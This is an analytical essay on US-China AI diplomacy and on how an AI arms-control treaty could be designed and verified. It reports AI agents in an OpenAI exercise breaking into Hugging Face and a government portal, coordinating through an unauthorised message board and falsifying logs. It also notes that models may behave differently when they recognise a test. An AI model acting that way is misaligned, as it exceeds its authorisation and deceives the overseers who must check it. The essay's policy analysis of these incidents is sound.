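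The largest obstacle in these cases seems to be rivalry, rather than misunderstanding or disagreement about ethics. Both governments understand that American chip controls are meant to keep China behind. Xiao said the dialogue became harder whenever new sanctions came out, and concludes that the main obstacles to cooperation are "less technical than political". James Andrew Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, gives more weight to differences in how the two sides perceive risk. At the October event that China Daily reported, he cited these differences and a lack of data as reasons not to treat AI as an arms control issue yet.

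Rivalry can also create misunderstandings by keeping people apart. In a 2019 talk, Brian Tse, who now heads Concordia AI, worried that Chinese scientists would struggle to get American visas and that Americans would become afraid to associate with them. Seven years later, Xiao reports that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet, and she wants venues in third countries where taking part would not put anyone's future travel at risk.

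## Official talks and agreements since 2023

Private experts can compare their concerns and definitions, but only officials can make promises for a government. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2023, and each side has published its own account of most meetings. Differences between the accounts suggest what each government was willing to be held to.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

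Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England in November 2023. The declaration imposed no obligations, but the 28 countries and the EU that signed it recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They named problems with controlling the models as one cause.

Neither delegation focused on human extinction. Vice President Kamala Harris said in London that an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI.

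Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, which took place only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House, American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Chinese officials objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and backed the United Nations as the main channel for governing the technology. Neither side's complaint was about AI escaping control.

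The next result came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published that statement in almost the same words, so it is clear that both leaders accepted it. The promise does not cover AI that interprets radar warnings or recommends targets to the person who decides, and neither government offered a way to check that the promise is kept.

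### China's plan and the United Nations

Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its rival AI Action Plan. The Chinese plan covers computing infrastructure, data, open-source models and help for developing countries, as well as risk assessment and safety testing. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai.

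The proposal is slightly at odds with China's insistence on the UN as the main channel, though Chinese officials present the two as complementary. A new organisation would also have practical advantages for China, which could set it up without every UN member's agreement and shape its rules from the start.

At the UN itself, and at the summits that followed Bletchley, the two governments have often supported the same text.

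| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
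| UN vote to appoint a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Against | For |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed |

The General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel in August 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel only advises, and governments can discuss AI at the Dialogue but cannot impose rules there. The United States still voted against the appointments to the panel, joined only by Paraguay. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

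### Agents that broke into real systems

Direct talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed to a new round on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). The former American officials Chow quotes supported the talks partly because the talks would show Washington where Chinese AI was advancing and where it was vulnerable. That argument could help persuade American hawks, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to be careful about what they disclose.

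Two months later, an accident gave the negotiators something specific to discuss. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face. An investigation published in August by METR, which evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the exercise's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

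According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, and Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal.

The Australian case matters more for diplomacy, because the system belonged to a foreign government. If the portal had been Chinese, investigators in Beijing would have found an intrusion by American software and perhaps some forged records. They could reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency, and they would have had little reason to believe a denial from Washington, since a guilty government would also deny it. An early warning from the American side, with technical details the investigators could check, would have been easier to believe.

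### The first dialogue and the Washington summit

The new talks began in September 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of economic consultations. It was the first only under that arrangement, as the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

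The delegations in Geneva came from the Chinese foreign ministry and from the American State Department and National Security Council. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent are closer to their presidents and meet more often, which should help keep AI on the agenda. But they mainly negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

Xi arrived in Washington later that month. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic with Xi, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026)). In the Chinese readout of that day's meeting, from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should develop their own strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, probably a reference to chip controls. He also supports further talks on risks and benefits,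 joint efforts against misuse, and continued human control.

The White House published the results late the following night. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they included a regular dialogue, with another meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches this in substance, with the same dialogue on "risks and benefits", the same channel and a next round in November.

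They left its most important details open. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The experts whom VOA interviewed had different thresholds in mind:

- Paul Triolo suggested any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
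- Melanie Sisson of Brookings separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought that anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

If the Australian breach had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold, but it might not have met Chan's unless it had caused serious harm. A low threshold would produce many reports, each revealing something about a company's models and weaknesses. With a high threshold, the warning might come only after the damage was obvious.

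Triolo also points out that a government cannot share information about incidents it doesn't know about. Each country first needs rules that make its own AI companies report serious incidents. China's existing duty to report serious cyber incidents would help. Reports required by California's SB 53 go to the state, but the federal government would use the channel.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the current relationship might not support much more than these limited results. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the summit's working groups might help stop disputes from escalating.

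### "Super intelligence"

The American and Chinese accounts of the Washington summit used different names for AI. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence" or SI, but Xinhua's announcement used "artificial intelligence" throughout. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is a polite response but not a promise to adopt it.

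China's later readouts suggest a compromise in which officials use the American term, 超级智能 (superintelligence), when they report what Americans say, and otherwise keep 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI. In the September readout, Trump speaks of 人工智能. In the readout of the next meeting, two months later, he wants more cooperation on 超级智能, while Xi still says 人工智能 a few lines earlier.

Most American researchers don't share Trump's use of "superintelligence" for ordinary AI either, so the dispute does not reflect a cultural difference. But it could cause trouble in a negotiation. Under the researchers' definition, a ban on developing superintelligence would not affect today's chatbots, but under Trump's it would cover the whole industry.

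### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had set out American hopes, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences.

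The day after the meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways:

1. Humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
2. AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
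3. No major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

These rules can give different answers in the same case. The first forbids a general from approving an offensive and then leaving a swarm of drones to choose its own targets. Under the second, the answer depends on whether a single strike is a "major action". The third allows it, because a person was involved in launching the operation. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, raises the same problem and notes that the American government has not explained how much human involvement would be enough.

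The Chinese readout is much more general and does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI's safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The only agreement the readout attributes to both leaders is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Neither government published a joint text on AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

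Trump's own remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have some limits on AI, at least minimal ones. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026)). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on sensible rules together, according to United Daily News. The newspaper lists finance, trade and foreign ministers among the officials at the meeting, but no defence minister from either country.

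Most likely, Xi repeated his usual language about human control, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent then described the exchange more precisely than either leader had. Xi may instead have accepted a military rule that Beijing preferred not to publish. The two accounts don't contradict each other, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. But a Chinese official could cite his own government's readout to deny that any such rule existed.

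Lack of time does not explain the missing text, because on the same day Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". All three governments published similar versions of it (Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026)). The declaration also deals with UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, but its reported contents do not include AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)), but publishing it at least made clear what the leaders had agreed to.

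The lack of an agreed text matters most for the armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. A person would still be involved in each decision, but might have only a few seconds to disagree.

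On the same trip, Trump said at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology almost completely good, with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. His opposition to global regulation is compatible with what he told Fox News if he meant that two powerful countries could settle a few limits between themselves, but it is harder to reconcile with China's preference for the UN.

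The talks did not slow the competition, either. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules in the latest attempt to limit China's computing power. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. Bessent therefore led both the American side of the AI dialogue and one of the two bodies behind the rule. He told CNBC that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

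### After Shenzhen

United Daily News reported in November that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, and that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultations. By 3 December, neither government appeared to have announced the meeting or its results. It may have been held privately or postponed.

The silence is noticeable because other parts of the same trade process received publicity. The two countries had agreed to a farm trade working group in the same round of talks as the first AI dialogue. On 25 November, China's commerce ministry issued a statement calling the discussions at the group's first meeting frank, deep and constructive (ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026)).

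Military contacts have also continued. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval and air officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). These groups would be well suited to turning Bessent's principle into procedures, but the article does not mention AI among their subjects and describes slow progress even on a memorandum about preventing accidents.

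Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (Argumenty i Fakty, 2026) quotes Trump as saying Xi will attend. AI is on the agenda mainly as a source of growth. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists innovation in AI and manufacturing as one of the American hosts' three priorities, alongside deregulation and energy.

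The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Sky News Arabia reports that they were already exchanging accusations over business regulations before the Miami meeting. If the truce collapsed, how they handled the AI dialogue would be an early test of whether either side valued it for its own sake.

### Culture or interest

China has consistently called the UN the main channel for governing AI, while the United States now prefers to deal with China directly. Culture is a poor explanation for this difference. The United States led a UN resolution on AI in March 2024, then voted against a UN panel on AI less than two years later, after a change of administration. Many of its Western allies voted for the panel.

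National interest explains both positions better. China can expect support from many developing countries at the UN, and the smaller Western groups that discuss AI safety have often left it out. The United States has the strongest AI companies and loses influence in any body where each country has one vote. China also accepts bilateral talks when they suit it. When asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun supported both the UN and the bilateral talks (Peng (2026), in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). If this explanation is right, Beijing would become less enthusiastic about the UN if Chinese companies took a clear lead in AI.

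The two governments also disagree about whether development or security should come first. From Wu's speech at Bletchley to the 2025 action plan, Chinese officials have tied AI governance to every country's right to develop the technology. That position appeals to governments with very different traditions, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's resolution on building AI capacity. It also serves China's interests, because those countries could become customers for Chinese models and allies against export controls.

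Trump wants rapid development at home and as few international rules as possible, while his officials use security to justify limits on what China can buy. "Security first" therefore no longer describes the American position very well. Both governments now favour development and disagree mainly about China's access to the means of achieving it. Two countries with a common culture would probably have much the same dispute over access to chips.

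In Shenzhen, the American side announced a specific understanding that nobody had written down, while the Chinese side published a cautious official text. In Lima two years earlier, both had published the same sentence. What happened in Shenzhen does not fit the claim, often made in writing about negotiation, that the Chinese prefer broad principles and personal trust while Americans want a detailed contract.

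Whether the two governments put an agreement in writing seems to depend on what each would gain. An unwritten agreement let Bessent present a success without giving Trump's critics any rules to attack, and it left the Chinese military free to interpret "human control" as it liked. Both governments may be satisfied with that for now, but it would work much less well in a crisis, when each would need to know what the other thought it had promised.

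## What a treaty would have to settle

A binding agreement would have to spell out what the Shenzhen understanding left open. The differences in attitude that could block it concern how likely a catastrophe is, how much a country should reveal to a rival, and who would lose from a halt in AI development. The other differences described so far would not prevent a treaty. Negotiators don't have to agree about Daoism, and Chinese optimism about AI products would not stop Beijing from agreeing to limit hacking agents.

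### Scope

Incident reports require the least agreement. Both governments need only accept that an AI agent out of control in a hospital's computers is bad, and that mistaking it for an attack would be worse. The people handling the reports would not need a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. The remaining work is practical. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that no public statement specified who would staff the new incident channel or what should happen after an alert. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists.

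A military agreement needs a shared belief that people should control the use of force. Both governments already profess this belief, but compliance would be hard to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged how well countries could verify different agreements now and after five years of serious effort. They rated the ability to verify rules for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" now and "limited" in five years, because the weapons move around and armies keep them secret. They thought nobody could yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but that five years of work would probably make this possible. The military rule that Bessent announced is therefore among the hardest to check.

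Of the terms a treaty might include, limits on training require the most agreement about risk. A government that expected bigger models to bring large economic gains and very little danger would have no reason to accept a limit.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a middle option, in which each country would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it, but could make the run as large as it liked. This requires only that both countries want to avoid surprises.

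### Verification

David Sacks argues that nobody could check China's compliance. Whether he is right depends on what inspectors would have to see. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The main proposals involve checking three things.

| Method | What inspectors look at | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
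| Counting chips | Serial numbers, inventory records | How much computing power a country has, and where | Possible now, but takes many people |
| Monitoring large data centres | Power use, network traffic | When laboratories run experiments, and which sites do secret work | Sensors and analysis need development |
| Inspecting training runs | Code, data and records of the computation | How a laboratory builds its models | Needs years of work |

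*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains how inspectors could count chips under American export controls. They would visit a data centre, read the serial numbers on the chips and compare them with the numbers reported to the Commerce Department. A treaty would also have to cover chips made in China, which do not appear in American export records. Washington would learn from the count how many banned Nvidia chips Chinese companies had obtained, so Beijing would probably want an amnesty first.

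Monitoring a data centre can reveal a lot even if inspectors never see a model. War on the Rocks points out that a series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

Secret sites are a further problem. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 30,000 such chips a little over three months. A hidden site with 750 chips would need

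10²⁶ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than ten years. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third every year, the hidden site could do the job in under five months after three years. A treaty would therefore have to lower its threshold over time, which would bring more and smaller sites under inspection.

Inspecting a training run without stealing its secrets is the most ambitious idea. In outline, Harack and colleagues describe a scheme like this:

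1. Devices in the data centre's network turn the data passing through into short codes called cryptographic commitments. The codes reveal nothing about the data, but the laboratory cannot later substitute different data without the codes failing to match.
2. When the other country asks for a check, the laboratory sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, then test whether the run followed the rules.
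4. Only the result leaves the building.

Much of this technology is familiar, but nobody has built the whole system or shown that it could withstand a government determined to cheat. Building the checks into AI chips would be harder still because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can fully examine an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. China might also be suspicious of such chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips sold to China contained tracking devices or backdoors.

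Methods that rely on people could start sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among its six layers of verification. It also warns that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreign inspectors might well be prosecuted for espionage.

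Sacks is therefore right that the United States could not confidently verify a limit on training today. But that is a reason to develop tools to verify one, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare them.

### Why China might resist inspection

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies a general theory of arms control by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. They argue that arms treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a country's security. This problem applies to every country, but people offer two reasons why China might be especially reluctant to accept inspections.

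One reason for China to resist disclosure is that it has usually been the weaker party. A small nuclear force is safer if an attacker cannot be sure where the missiles are. Washington could use a full count of China's AI chips to see how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

The other is strategic culture, meaning habits of thought about war and security that outlast particular governments. Its proponents often cite Sunzi's *The Art of War*, which says that all warfare is based on deception. However, *Cultural Realism* (1995), a study of Ming dynasty strategy by the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, found that Chinese strategists thought much like Western believers in power politics, and that the Ming used force more readily when they were stronger. Modern Chinese secrecy may also come more from the Communist Party than from Sunzi.

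The United States has often refused intrusive checks too. During the 1987 talks on intermediate-range missiles, it demanded short-notice inspections of any suspected site. It dropped the demand once the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American sites. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect its biodefence work and companies' secrets.

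### China's arms control record

If China's resistance to inspections comes from a cultural habit of secrecy, it should persist whether China is weak or strong. If it comes from weakness, China is likely to accept checks that do it little harm, refuse those that expose its disadvantages, and become more open as it catches up. Four cases help to test these explanations.

China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for years as a superpower monopoly and joined only in 1992. The delay is weak evidence of a cultural aversion to such treaties, because France also waited until 1992. Joining required little of China, since the treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear-armed states and does not require inspections of their weapons. China also lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of its civilian nuclear plants. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests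 these inspections as a precedent for AI, because Chinese regulators work alongside the foreign inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence against the cultural explanation. China ratified it in 1997 and has since hosted several hundred inspections, including at commercial chemical plants. It had an unusual reason to join, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China. China was more wary of challenge inspections, which let one member demand a search of any site in another at short notice. It had some reason to be wary, since in 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in Saudi Arabia found none, and the United States did not apologise. American law restricts inspections too. It lets the president refuse one on national security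 grounds and bans inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

China and the United States both signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. During the negotiations, China objected to letting countries use their own intelligence to demand inspections. The United States had a large advantage in intelligence, so the objection fits the weakness explanation. China's signature fits it less well, because China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests to the United States' more than 1,000, and a ban made it harder to catch up. Johnston's *Social States* (2008) argues that China signed partly because it cared about its international reputation. If so, other countries' opinions could also affect whether China accepts limits on AI.

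In 2020 the Trump administration pressed China to join its nuclear arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then China's top arms control official, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first came down to its level. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700 in its military stockpile. A weaker country of any culture would have reason to refuse such talks, since they could lock in its inferiority or expose its forces. If China's arsenal came close to America's and it still refused all transparency, a cultural explanation for its refusal would look much stronger.

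National interest explains China's record better than culture does, though reputation seems to matter too. This suggests that Beijing might accept AI inspections if they applied equally to both countries and did not expose its shortage of chips. It would probably resist any system that let American intelligence agencies choose what to inspect.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear arms control worked best when inspectors could tell a forbidden object from a permitted one. A missile silo is hard to mistake for anything else. War on the Rocks contrasts it with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors could find a data centre as easily as a silo, but its use would be as hard to determine as a fermenter's, because the same chips can serve a chatbot, a weapons programme or a search for new drugs. The Biological Weapons Convention, which still has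 no inspection system, may therefore be a closer precedent for an AI treaty than the nuclear treaties are.

Some nuclear treaties rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that expected the first superintelligence to give it permanent dominance would not have that reason to accept equality. If AI is more like electricity, this difference from nuclear weapons matters much less.

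AI also changes faster than missiles do, and better algorithms can make a limit obsolete. Unlike a warhead, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem Dong (2026) notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if negotiators concentrate on physical things such as chips.

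### Venue and membership

A treaty between only China and the United States would be easier to negotiate, but a company could move its training to a third country. Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. The treaty would eventually need to include the countries that host large data centres and those that make chips or chipmaking equipment.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China claims the island and would not sign a treaty that recognised it as a state. Taiwan already belongs to APEC, alongside China and the United States, under the name Chinese Taipei, and a treaty could use a similar arrangement.

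Other countries would also want something in return. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and that the organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention helps its members with peaceful uses of chemistry. An AI treaty could offer safe models or computing power. China's emphasis on development would make it a natural supporter of this, while Trump's dislike of "globalist regulation" would be an obstacle.

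The disagreement over venue need not prevent a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves before opening it to other countries. Washington and Beijing could do the same and then take their text to the UN. Some governments would resent being presented with a finished deal, as China did in the 1960s.

### Who may fall behind

Who gains from a limit depends on its form. If a treaty capped every training run at 10²⁷ operations, a leading country already at the cap would have to stop there, while a country behind it could catch up. If the treaty instead froze each country's stock of chips, the leading country would stay ahead. The United States would therefore prefer the freeze and China the cap, even if their officials had the same fears about AI.

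After the September summit, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

A fixed ratio is one compromise, but it can cause resentment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and Britain each. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

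Export controls are the most obvious thing to trade, although negotiators kept them out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China could then accept monitoring in exchange for chips. China would have to trust the United States to keep selling, and the United States would have to trust China not to expel the inspectors once it had the chips.

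### Three designs

The broadest design is a treaty meant to cover every country with advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications available. Its members would have to settle on one definition of superintelligence. They would also have to agree that it is possible, that nobody can yet build it safely, and that the danger justifies giving up faster progress, though they could still disagree about free speech and privacy. Some senior Chinese and Western scientists believe all three claims, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has said that it does.

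A narrow agreement between the United States and China would cover only dangers that both already recognise. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the two countries to find common ground on keeping AI from helping criminals and terrorists with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Brian Wong proposes a joint committee of officials and private experts to maintain tests for dangerous autonomy and power-seeking in AI agents. The two sides would need to agree that certain events are bad for both, but they could still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

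The narrow design does not address the threat the two governments pose to each other. Both would want to stop a criminal gang from using AI to attack a power grid, but each might want to keep the same ability for itself. Harack and colleagues think a robust agreement on making cyberweapons is infeasible, because countries can develop and store them in secret. An agreement limited to criminals and terrorists would be easier to reach, but it would not cover government hackers, who are some of the most capable.

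Under the third design, each country would keep its own rules and accept some of the other's safety tests. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a modest version, "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries share warnings and testing methods to strengthen their own systems. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that both governments are already moving towards deciding which powerful models companies may release. Each country would then have a regulator that the other could deal with, though China still tolerates open releases.

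Civil aviation shows how mutual recognition can work. Since 2017, American and Chinese regulators have had a procedure for recognising each other's aircraft safety approvals. China could still act on its own judgement, and in March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

Mutual recognition needs the least agreement on values, since China could keep its political tests for chatbots and the United States could ignore them. It also needs little agreement on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. But each side must trust the other's regulator to be competent and honest about the tests they share. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that reports by developers do not replace outside checks, and a certificate from a rival government would raise similar doubts. Parallel rules would do nothing to limit a race unless both countries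 set the same limits.

### One framework or many

Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who argues that governments define AI's dangers to suit themselves, concludes that a single framework for managing AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary". In her 2025 article she proposes that countries acknowledge and manage their different perceptions of risk. They would run "competitive governance laboratories", in which governments test different rules in practice and learn from one another. This approach favours parallel rules over a global treaty and has the advantage of starting from how governments already behave.

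The argument works well for harms that stay mostly within one country. If China regulates companion chatbots strictly and Britain does not, each can watch the results and change its rules. The argument works less well when one country's failure harms everyone. An AI that escaped from a badly regulated laboratory could spread to countries with excellent rules, and after a large enough disaster there might be no chance to learn from it. Some risks are real regardless of who defines them, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

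Dong argues in a 2026 essay that countries should build the means of verification before they trust each other, and that even rivals will need to agree on how to test and monitor the most capable systems. Governments could share a few tests while keeping their own lists of dangers. An American official might support a test for whether a model can copy itself because he fears extinction, and a Chinese official might support the same test because she fears cyberattacks. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, similarly examines how broad goals could become concrete claims that each side can check.

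Even if the two governments agreed on shared tests, they would still have to decide what happens when a model fails one. Their different views of the danger would matter again if one government wanted to stop training and the other wanted only to add a filter.
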